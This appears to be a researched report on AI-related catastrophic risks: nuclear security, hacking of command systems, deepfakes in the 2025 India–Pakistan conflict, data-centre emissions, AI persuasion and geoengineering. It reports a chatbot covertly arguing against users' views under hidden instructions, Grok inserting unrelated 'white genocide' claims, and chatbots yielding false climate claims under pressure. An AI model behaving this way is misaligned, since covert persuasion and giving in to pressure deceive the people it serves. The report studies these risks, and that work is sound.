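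Something like this happened on a smaller scale when the classifier flagged harmless conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. However, it monitored only a share of Claude's traffic, and it cannot protect a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Anthropic has offered its method to other companies, which may be more valuable than another percentage point of accuracy, because a would-be bomb maker can choose the least guarded model.

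### Breaking into nuclear systems

A hacker who wanted to launch an American missile would have to forge an order that the launch crews accept. The crews check coded orders against codes they already hold, and more than one officer has to take part in a launch. The equipment is largely separate from the public internet. Obtaining the codes, reaching the isolated network and getting past the crews would each be extremely hard. Other countries disclose less about their procedures, but all have strong reasons to guard against an unauthorized launch.

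Intruders have more ways into the other parts of the system. An intruder in a warning network could try to create a false attack or hide a real one, though a convincing false attack would require matching data from satellites and radars. An intruder in a communications network could delay or block orders. In 2010 a hardware fault cut normal contact between an American base and 50 of its nuclear missiles for most of an hour. No missiles launched, because they need a valid order. During a crisis, though, officers might have mistaken such a fault for the start of an attack.

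Maintenance networks and suppliers are probably the easiest targets, because engineers have to bring in spare parts, laptops and software updates. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines and came to light in 2010, reached a plant that was not connected to the internet, probably on a removable drive. In 2020 hackers got into the business networks of the US National Nuclear Security Administration through a tampered update to SolarWinds, a widely used network-management program. In 2025 other hackers entered some of the agency's systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Both intrusions show that hackers can get into a nuclear organisation through ordinary business software, but the US government reported no effect on nuclear weapons in either case.

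Old hardware offers some protection against hacking. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to its nuclear forces. Few hackers had ever seen such a machine, and none could reach it over the internet. AI tools find flaws best when they can examine and test a copy of the software, and a copy is harder to get for a rare military system than for a commercial one. However, old equipment breaks down, and its makers often stop fixing its flaws.

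Modernisation is removing some of this protection. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade to run and renew its nuclear forces. It also reports that proposals for the new command network include commercial systems. These are more capable and easier to repair, but attackers can buy the same products and practise on them. Long also thinks AI agents could be useful for routine maintenance, such as updating software and encryption keys. He considers the risk modest, but an agent with permission to change software on many machines would be an attractive target.

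Only a few states now have the skill, patience and intelligence to attempt the most serious intrusions. AI may widen that group. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups already use it in cyber operations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity. Its higher rating, "Critical", would apply to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI lists the hacking of military systems among the possible results. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, and they have the advantage of owning the code.

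States capable of such an operation seldom want a nuclear war. They mostly want to spy, but spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in. A government that finds an intruder in a communications network during a crisis can't easily tell whether the intruder is reading messages or preparing to disable the network before a strike. Most American nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, so even an attack meant to weaken only conventional forces could look like an attempt to prevent nuclear retaliation. Such a misreading could follow from the intruder's discovery alone, and it is a more plausible route to catastrophe than hackers launching a weapon.

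### Faking an attack or an order

Fakes spread widely on both sides when India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in May 2025. An altered video of a press conference appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Other people passed off old footage and video-game scenes as combat. Rumours also spread that Indian strikes had caused a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site. India denied hitting the site, and the IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked.

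No public evidence shows that any of these fakes changed a military decision by either government. Records of private discussions may later show otherwise, but the known events have simpler explanations. Each side was responding to real strikes, and the fighting stopped on 10 May after senior officers of the two armies spoke by telephone. A few days later, Pakistan's foreign minister praised the air force in parliament by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper, apparently made with AI. This shows that fakes can fool senior officials, though the only result in this case was an embarrassing speech.

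Earlier cases fit the same pattern:

| Fake | How it spread | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, 2016 (a false article, no AI) | A website | Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too; Israel denied the threat |
| Order for US military families to leave South Korea, 2017 (no AI) | Phone and social media messages | US forces told families to ignore it |
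| Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, 2022 (AI) | A hacked news site and social media | He rejected it in a video of his own |
| Russia's president declaring martial law near Ukraine, 2023 (apparently AI) | Hacked radio and television stations | The Kremlin denied it |

The 2016 article, which was plain text, came closest to provoking an exchange of nuclear threats. AI makes fakes easier to produce and more convincing, but it did not create the problem. The 2017 messages could have been more dangerous than they look, because if they had led to a real evacuation, North Korea might have read it as preparation for an American attack.

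A faked launch order has almost no chance of working by itself. Missile crews wait for a coded message, so a forger who could perfectly imitate a president's voice would still need the codes. Faked evidence of an attack would have to go through more steps to cause a launch, but those steps are less tightly guarded. For example, a fake video might show an Indian missile destroying a Pakistani air base. The video spreads, television stations broadcast it, and a minister asks the army whether it is true. The army telephones the base, checks its radar and perhaps sends an aircraft. If the base answers, the fake fails within minutes. This check is the hardest step for a forger to get past, and the fakes of May 2025 were never seriously put through it.

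Even a real missile does not always lead to war. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Relations were fairly calm at the time, though, and Pakistan might have responded very differently during the two countries' conflict in May 2025.

A fake could do harm even if nobody in a warning centre believed it. It might persuade leaders that a crisis is worse than it is, which would make them more likely to trust a false alarm from a real sensor. It might also enrage the public and make a government feel it has to respond to an attack it privately doubts. The risk is probably higher between India and Pakistan than between the United States and Russia, because Indian and Pakistani missiles would need only a few minutes to arrive and neither country is known to have missile-warning satellites like the American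 or Russian ones.

If leaders come to expect forgeries, they may also dismiss a real video in which the rival president announces a ceasefire or admits an accidental launch. A telephone line between officials in the two governments who know one another is a better safeguard than software that detects fake videos, because it doesn't depend on judging whether a video is real.

### Which form adds the most risk

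AI help for terrorists probably adds the least risk before 2031. AI does little to help them get fissile material, which is scarce, and one bomb would cause a global catastrophe only if it started a larger war. AI help for a state close to building a nuclear weapon could add somewhat more risk, mainly by making its enemies more nervous.

Fakes are already common, and the next crisis between nuclear powers will almost certainly produce more. But the checks against them have worked so far. The chatbot's mistaken report on the Chinese ship wasn't a fake, but it got much further than any of these videos because it reached officers as finished intelligence. A forger who could get false material into such intelligence would be much more dangerous than one with a large audience on social media.

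Hacking probably adds the most to the risk, although there is too little public evidence to estimate how much. Serious hacking attempts will be rarer than fakes, but a successful one could damage the sensors and telephone lines that governments use to expose a fake. For example, a hacker who cut the telephone line to an air base while a false video about the base spread would remove the easiest way to disprove the video. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping a crisis line on separate equipment from the networks that an enemy is most likely to attack.

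## AI's effect on greenhouse gas emissions

AI runs mostly in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need electricity day and night. Power stations that burn coal or gas to supply them release carbon dioxide (CO2), the main cause of global warming. AI also affects emissions elsewhere, for example by helping an oil company find more oil or a grid operator waste less wind power. These indirect effects are harder to measure than electricity use, but they could be much larger.

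### Electricity use to 2030

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics, published the report *Energy and AI*. The report's chapter *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA expected them to use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 percent of the total, but to cause less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

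The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, barely changes that forecast. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and the agency now expects 950 TWh in 2030. It considers much faster growth before then less likely, because grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips are in short supply, but it sees more room for growth afterwards. The 2025 report's forecasts for 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh, if AI spreads slowly, to more than 1,700 TWh. All these forecasts depend on investors continuing to pay for construction.

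Data centres also handle email, video and ordinary business software. The IEA counts AI-focused centres separately, and their electricity use grew by 50 percent in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), projects that it will triple by 2030, while conventional centres will use 40 percent more. Together with the IEA's totals, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of data-centre electricity use from about a third to slightly over half.

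Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. That was 0.5 percent of the world's CO2 from burning fuel. The IEA expects these emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035. An article by IEA analysts in the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia puts the figure at up to 500 million if adoption is rapid. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in these projections because power grids are becoming cleaner.

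### Why the estimates differ

Some published figures are several times higher. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres cause 2.5 to 3.7 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Their electricity use alone can't account for that much. The world emits roughly 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so 2.5 percent would be about 1.4 billion tonnes. Divided by data centres' 415 TWh, that is 3.3 kg per kWh, more than three times what a coal plant emits. The estimate probably covers much more than data centres, since *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives a similar range, 2.1 to 3.9 percent, for all digital technology, including networks, phones and computers.

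Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, arrived at much lower numbers by counting individual buildings. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and identified the AI-oriented ones from public evidence and technical features such as liquid cooling. The AI-oriented centres used 57 TWh of electricity in 2024 and emitted 20.4 million tonnes. On current policies, the researchers project 250 TWh and 68.7 million tonnes in 2030, with the United States responsible for 73 percent of the emissions. Their electricity figure for 2030 is about half of what the IEA's growth rates imply. The inventory includes only expansion plans that companies have made public and can miss AI work in buildings that look ordinary from outside, so its total is probably too low, and it is more useful for showing where the emissions come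 from.

Emissions depend heavily on a data centre's location. Xie and colleagues cite 7 grams per kWh in Sweden and 554 grams in Poland. Even within one country, studies disagree about which power plants serve which data centres. The inventory implies about 370 grams per kWh for American AI centres in 2024. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) gives a higher figure, 545 grams, for the country's largest data centres, probably because many are on grids that burn a lot of fossil fuel.

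Estimates of AI's emissions can use average or marginal figures. The average is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output, while the marginal figure covers only the plants that produce more when demand rises. On a grid that gets half its power from gas and half from low-carbon sources, the wind farms and reactors are usually already producing all they can when a new data centre connects, so the gas plants meet the extra demand. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) puts life-cycle emissions at 0.281 kg per kWh for such a mix and 0.537 kg for gas alone, so the average would understate the increase by almost half. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) points out that the marginal figure may be close to zero on a sunny afternoon with surplus solar power. Over several years, the increase in emissions depends on which plants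 companies build or keep open because of the new demand.

In 2025 Georgia Power, an American utility, planned to run coal units for years past their scheduled closing dates, citing growth in demand that came mostly from data centres. A one-gigawatt coal unit that runs half the time emits more than 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year, but an estimate based on the grid's average emissions would attribute little of this to the new customers. Not all extra coal burning is due to AI. Razzouk (2026), in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, attributes the 2025 rise in American coal use to expensive gas.

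Many developers now generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. A new transmission line can take four to eight years, but a company can install gas turbines on its own site within weeks. Xie and colleagues expect on-site power to supply 20 percent of the electricity for American AI centres by 2030. In Texas, AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. A cleaner grid would cut that to 10 million, but planned on-site gas, which estimates based only on grid averages leave out, would raise it back to 16 million.

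Most estimates also leave out manufacturing. The IEA's figure excludes emissions from making the chips and the steel and cement for the buildings, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. For digital technology as a whole, about 30 percent of emissions come from materials, manufacturing and transport. If the share were the same for data centres, 380 million tonnes from electricity would mean about 540 million tonnes in total. The share for AI chips is probably lower, because they run around the clock while phones and laptops are idle most of the time.

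### From electricity to warming

CO2 stays in the air for so long that the warming it causes depends mainly on the total amount emitted, and hardly on the year. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The calculation then has two steps:

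emissions = electricity used × CO2 per kWh

warming = emissions in billions of tonnes × 0.00045°C

If data centres use the 950 TWh projected for 2030 and their power emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, slightly less than the 2024 average of about 0.43 kg, they will emit 0.38 billion tonnes that year. Each year at that level would add about 0.00017°C of warming, or between 0.0001 and 0.00024°C using the IPCC's range for warming per tonne of CO2. Counting every data centre as AI overstates AI's emissions, while leaving out manufacturing understates them.

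| Source of the electricity | Emissions per kWh | Emissions from 950 TWh | Warming per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon | 0.025 kg | 0.02 billion tonnes | 0.00001°C |
| Half low-carbon, half gas | 0.281 kg | 0.27 billion tonnes | 0.00012°C |
| Example above | 0.4 kg | 0.38 billion tonnes | 0.00017°C |
| Gas | 0.537 kg | 0.51 billion tonnes | 0.00023°C |
| Half coal, half gas | 0.751 kg | 0.71 billion tonnes | 0.00032°C |

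Every row except the example uses life-cycle figures that include other gases such as methane. The IPCC's ratio does not describe these gases exactly, but correcting for this would not change the order of magnitude.

Data centres would have to emit about 222 billion tonnes of CO2 to warm the planet by 0.1°C. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, they would have to use 555,000 TWh of electricity to emit that much. The whole world used about 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, and would take roughly 19 years to use 555,000 TWh at that rate. Data centres would take 585 years at 950 TWh a year, their projected use in 2030. To cause 0.1°C of warming by 2100, they would have to average about 7,400 TWh a year, nearly eight times that projection, even if grids never became cleaner.

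If data centre emissions rise steadily to the 350 million tonnes the IEA projects for 2035, they will total nearly 3 billion tonnes over the ten years from 2026. That would cause a little over a thousandth of a degree of warming, about as much as one month of the world's current emissions from burning fuel.

### Air, water and power bills

People who live near a data centre may be much worse off than these figures suggest. Gas turbines and diesel generators at data centres emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, have fought the turbines at xAI's data centre there. Cooling can also use a lot of water in places that have little to spare. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports local protest over water in Johor, Malaysia.

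Data centres could raise or lower electricity bills. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) projects that they will take between 9 and 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from about 5 percent in 2025. Where power is scarce, this growth requires new plants and lines, and households may have to help pay for them even if a data centre uses less power than its owner predicted. The IEA points out that where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs more widely, which can lower prices.

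These harms deserve regulation, and some could shorten lives. But they depend on conditions at each site, and local authorities can do a lot to limit them with pollution limits, water permits and connection charges. Even a very badly run data centre would not cause anything close to a global catastrophe.

### Emissions that AI enables

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, guide drills and predict equipment failures, which can make more fuel worth extracting. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil forecast that digital tools, including machine learning, could raise production in a large American oilfield by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The net increase would be smaller, because extra supply lowers the price and leads other producers to pump less. But oil and gas cause more than half of all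 CO2 from burning fuel, so raising their use by 2 percent would add about as much CO2 as all data centres are likely to emit in 2035.

Gas plants built for data centres could also keep running after the data centres stop needing them. Kauf lists 47 gigawatts of proposed or planned on-site gas projects in the United States. The IEA found from satellite images that developers had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of such projects, and estimates that on-site gas may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If 27 gigawatts ran at full power for 30 years, at 0.537 kg per kWh, they would emit about 3.8 billion tonnes and warm the planet by 0.0017°C. That is a lot for one industry to emit, but the added warming would be tiny compared with the warming already under way.

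Another increase comes from the rebound effect, where people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper, cancelling some or all of the saving. This has happened with AI itself. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold that year, they did the equivalent of 15 times as much work as in 2024. Their electricity use rose partly because video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a text answer.

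The same can happen in transport. If a route planner cuts fuel use per kilometre by 10 percent, driving about 11 percent further cancels the saving. Self-driving cars could have a bigger effect by attracting people who now take the train or bus.

AI may also make the whole economy grow faster, and a richer world usually buys more flights, buildings and goods. The IEA estimates that growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. It expects most of the extra growth to come from rich countries' service industries, which use relatively little energy. If emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, the 35 billion tonnes emitted each year from burning fuel would increase by 0.35 to 1.4 billion. The added emissions could therefore be one to four times those of the data centres themselves.

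### Emissions that AI could avoid

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic detailed estimate. It calculates how much AI could cut emissions by 2035 in each of three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving per year in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast supply and demand, and help grids take up to 20 percent more from solar and wind farms | 1.8 billion tonnes |
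| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes |
| Cars | Encourage shared trips, find cheaper battery materials, place chargers better | 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes |
| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes |

They compare this with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centres. The upper end is well above the IEA's projection, partly because they assume that no type of power plant becomes cleaner and that electricity use keeps growing at its pre-2030 rate. If anything, these assumptions make the comparison less favourable to AI.

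The estimate of emissions savings is much less cautious. Stern and colleagues rated each green product on its cost, appeal and availability, judged how much AI would improve those ratings, and estimated the resulting market share from how earlier technologies had spread. The result therefore depends heavily on the ratings. More than half of the highest savings estimate comes from food, where substitutes would have to take 27 to 50 percent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. The calculation also leaves out rebound effects and uses of AI that increase emissions, such as finding oil. It is best seen as an estimate of what determined governments and companies might achieve, which is close to how Stern and colleagues describe it.

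The IEA has a more modest scenario, in which AI tools that already exist come into wide use in industry, transport and buildings. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10 percent of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's. Across all three sectors, wide use of these tools would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035, four times what data centres emit in the agency's central case. Companies can also use AI to find leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, in satellite images of oil and gas sites.

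A quarter of those savings would offset the data centres' emissions. Offsetting the emissions from the extra economic growth as well would take between half and slightly more than all of the savings. The agency says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption, and that the effect could be marginal without the right conditions. Its 2026 update gives little reason to think this has changed. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle, and open data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

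Without new policy, companies are most likely to use AI to cut emissions where doing so pays for itself. A supermarket chain will buy software that reduces its cooling bill, and a haulage firm will buy a better route planner. But these savings also make the activity cheaper, so they are the most exposed to rebound. Other uses save money for society but hardly any for the company that would have to act, such as sharing grid data with competitors or fixing a leak when gas is cheap. A press release from Systemiq, the consultancy where several of Stern's co-authors work, includes a warning that commercial incentives to use AI in socially productive ways may be weak without active public policy. A carbon price would help with both problems by rewarding companies for cutting emissions and keeping polluting activities from becoming too cheap.

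New materials could eventually reduce emissions more than any of these tools, but probably not by 2031. Google DeepMind's GNoME program identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. Researchers still have to make and test each promising one, and manufacturers then have to build factories. According to RiEnergia, researchers have so far produced only 0.01 percent of next-generation solar materials in experiments. Better weather and flood forecasts can save lives sooner, though they reduce the damage from warming more than the warming itself.

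### What it would take to cause dangerous warming

The world is heading for dangerous temperatures with little contribution from AI. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the website Carbon Brief about the International Energy Agency's November outlook, reports that the agency expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. For AI to be a main cause, it would have to add several tenths of a degree, and no plausible number of data centres could do that by 2031. Very fast economic growth could add that much warming if it were powered mostly by fossil fuels and lasted for decades.

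*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) studies AI's effect on the climate with a version of DICE, a well-known model in which the economy produces emissions and the resulting warming damages the economy. This version includes an AI sector that uses a lot of energy, speeds up growth, cuts some emissions and helps people adapt to climate change. The paper compares two futures. In one, AI is about as important as computers and the internet were, and in the other, it brings a new industrial revolution. Climate policy stays weak in both, with a global carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to only about $43 by 2100.

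| In 2100 | No added AI | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions per year | 61.8 billion tonnes | 76.2 billion tonnes | 111.1 billion tonnes |
| Warming | about 3.4°C | about 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

Warming in the right-hand column passes 4°C, the level above which Willis and colleagues at RAND saw potentially catastrophic outcomes. AI would be an important cause, adding 0.8°C of the total. AI's existing uses would then have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90 percent to cancel the increase.

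There are good reasons to think the 0.8°C is too high. The model starts from a world that warms by 3.4°C even without added AI, 1°C more than the minimum the IEA now expects. In the model, computing alone adds 40.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2100, more than the world now emits from burning fuel. If all of that came from electricity at 0.4 kg per kWh, it would take about 100,000 TWh, three and a half times present world electricity use, though the model's figure also includes manufacturing. The model has no separate energy sector, so it cannot account for companies switching to solar or nuclear power as their needs grow. Ye and colleagues say they kept the model simple on purpose, and it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

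A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the speed and length of the boom. Suppose that the amount of CO2 for each dollar of output falls by 3 percent a year. If the economy grows by about 3 percent, emissions stay flat at 35 billion tonnes. If AI pushes growth to 10 percent, they rise by 6.7 percent a year:

1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067

If the world economy grew by 10 percent a year, emissions would double roughly every 11 years. Compared with flat emissions, this would add less than 0.02°C of warming over five years and about 0.35°C over twenty. The world would have to open wells, mines and power stations at a rate it has never sustained on that scale. Keeping emissions flat would require CO2 per dollar to fall by about 9 percent a year, which is also far faster than the world economy has ever managed, but an economy that can grow by 10 percent a year can presumably build solar farms quickly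 too. Solar panels already met more than a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, according to Razzouk.

The effect of such a boom would depend largely on policy. In the model's industrial-revolution case, AI's share of the warming causes a lasting 23 percent loss of consumption, which an optimal carbon tax cuts to about 1 percent. The tax does this without holding AI back, since strong climate policy makes investment in AI more profitable by preventing damage that would shrink the economy. A delay in climate policy that raised the world's emissions by 1 percent, whether through ordinary politics or deliberate disinformation, would do as much harm each year as all the data centres in 2035.

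## Deliberate climate harm through disinformation and geoengineering

The world's data centres will probably add only about a thousandth of a degree of warming in ten years. Someone using AI to damage the climate deliberately could do more harm by influencing policy, which affects everybody's emissions. An oil company, a hostile state or a political movement could spread AI-written falsehoods to delay climate laws. A government could also intervene in the climate directly, although one that tried to cool the planet would probably believe it was helping.

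### From a false message to higher emissions

Disinformation warms the planet only if people come across it, believe it and still believe it when they vote. It also has to change enough minds to affect what politicians do, and the resulting policy has to raise emissions for years.

Climate disinformation is easy to produce. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a shift from denying climate change to exaggerating how climate policy will affect people's lives. One item in its dataset used AI-generated content to suggest that the British government was banning people from taking more than two flights a year. The paper argues that repeated exposure to such claims could change public attitudes and eventually policy, but this one example doesn't show how many people believed the claim.

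AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares these participants with people who had chatted about something non-political.

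| Who argued for the position | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. They still lost to the AI after practising against it, and matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when someone was making things up.

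In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, so AI could also change what people did with small sums of money. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, though, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hackenburg's team paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used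 the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The hidden campaign moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, although a finer scale showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the hidden campaign had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But more exposure did not seem to help. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most opportunities to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

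Users of the hidden version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball. Velez and colleagues kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues such as US climate policy.

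A rough calculation combines the two studies. Suppose a campaign gets 5 percent of voters to have an open conversation with its chatbot, each conversation moves support for a climate law by 21 points, and 15 percent of the effect lasts until the election:

0.05 × 21 × 0.15 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

That could decide a very close vote, but few elections are that close, and most voters choose on other issues. Warnings reduce the effect further. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was biased towards the opposing party made it 23 to 28 percent less persuasive.

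### Chatbots that argue for the science

The same technique can reduce climate scepticism. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* describes an experiment in which people stated their main reservation about climate change and a language model tried to answer it. Their conviction in that reservation fell substantially, including among Republicans, while a standard message about the scientific consensus had no such effect. About 35 to 40 percent of the change remained after a month. The conversations also made people more willing to donate to a climate charity.

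Other results are weaker. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two experiments in which ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on sceptics, and doubling the length of the conversation did not help. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) say in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that the reduction in scepticism had vanished within two weeks. In their own trial, 1,201 people who already worried about the climate discussed it with a chatbot, searched the web or did neither. A chatbot with specialist climate knowledge helped them rank actions more accurately by how much they cut emissions, but did not raise their support for climate policy, which was already high.

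*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots can also persuade people of false beliefs. Ordinary chatbots may also give false answers when pressed by users who already doubt the science, according to a report by UNESCO and University College London that Heath (2026) describes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*. AI's overall effect on climate opinion could therefore be harmful or helpful, and will depend largely on what the most popular chatbots say by default.

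Public opinion is only one influence on policy, alongside fuel prices, lobbying and relations between states. EDMO's *The COP31 failure, and how climate disinformation makes us numb* (2026) presents the collapse of November's UN climate summit in Turkey as a sign of a new world order. There is no evidence that AI-written messages caused the collapse.

Suppose, though, that a disinformation campaign succeeded completely in a country that emits 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, about as much as the United States, and delayed a steady decline in emissions to zero by four years. The delay would add four years of emissions at the present level, or 20 billion tonnes, and warm the planet by about 0.009°C. That is roughly seven times the warming that data centres are likely to add in ten years. If the whole world delayed by ten years, the extra warming would be about 0.16°C. This would do serious damage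 on top of existing warming, but no experiment suggests that AI persuasion could cause such a delay by itself.

### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would send slightly more sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect light. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, while the CO2 causing the warming would remain for centuries.

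If the flights stopped for good, the warming they had been masking would return within about ten years, which researchers call termination shock. If they had been masking 1°C, temperatures would rise by about 0.1°C a year, roughly four times the present rate, leaving farmers and ecosystems much less time to adapt. A pause of a few months would do little harm, and another country could take over the flights. The worst danger is that a nuclear war or an economic collapse would stop every country from flying, adding a climate disaster to the original one. A small, well-coordinated programme would carry far less risk, because it would mask less warming. To mask a full degree by 2031, a country would have to begin an enormous effort almost immediately.

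RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* describes geoengineering as a possible emergency brake if the world fails to stop global warming. A government facing deadly heat or failed harvests might start it without waiting for a treaty. Cooling the planet by a degree might cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which a large state could afford, and temperatures would start to fall within months. A company would struggle to pay for this alone, but it could sell the service to a government. The effects would cross borders. If the monsoon failed in India after China started geoengineering flights, Indian leaders might blame China whether or not the flights were responsible, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

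The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025) warned that work on carbon removal and on reflecting sunlight was accelerating "at a staggering pace". The projects were still small. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, had released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sold credits for the supposed cooling. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025. The same year, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor experiments. Florida banned geoengineering that year. At the start of 2026, none of these projects was close to cooling the planet, and no government had publicly announced a plan to do so.

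AI could help plan geoengineering. Machine-learning programs can imitate a slow climate simulation in a fraction of the time, so engineers can compare many more plans for where and when to release particles. AI could also suggest better particles or aircraft designs. But a program trained on simulations reproduces their errors, and nobody has observed large-scale geoengineering to check the simulations against. The greatest danger from AI here may be that a precise-looking forecast leads a government to believe it can cool its own territory without harming its neighbours.

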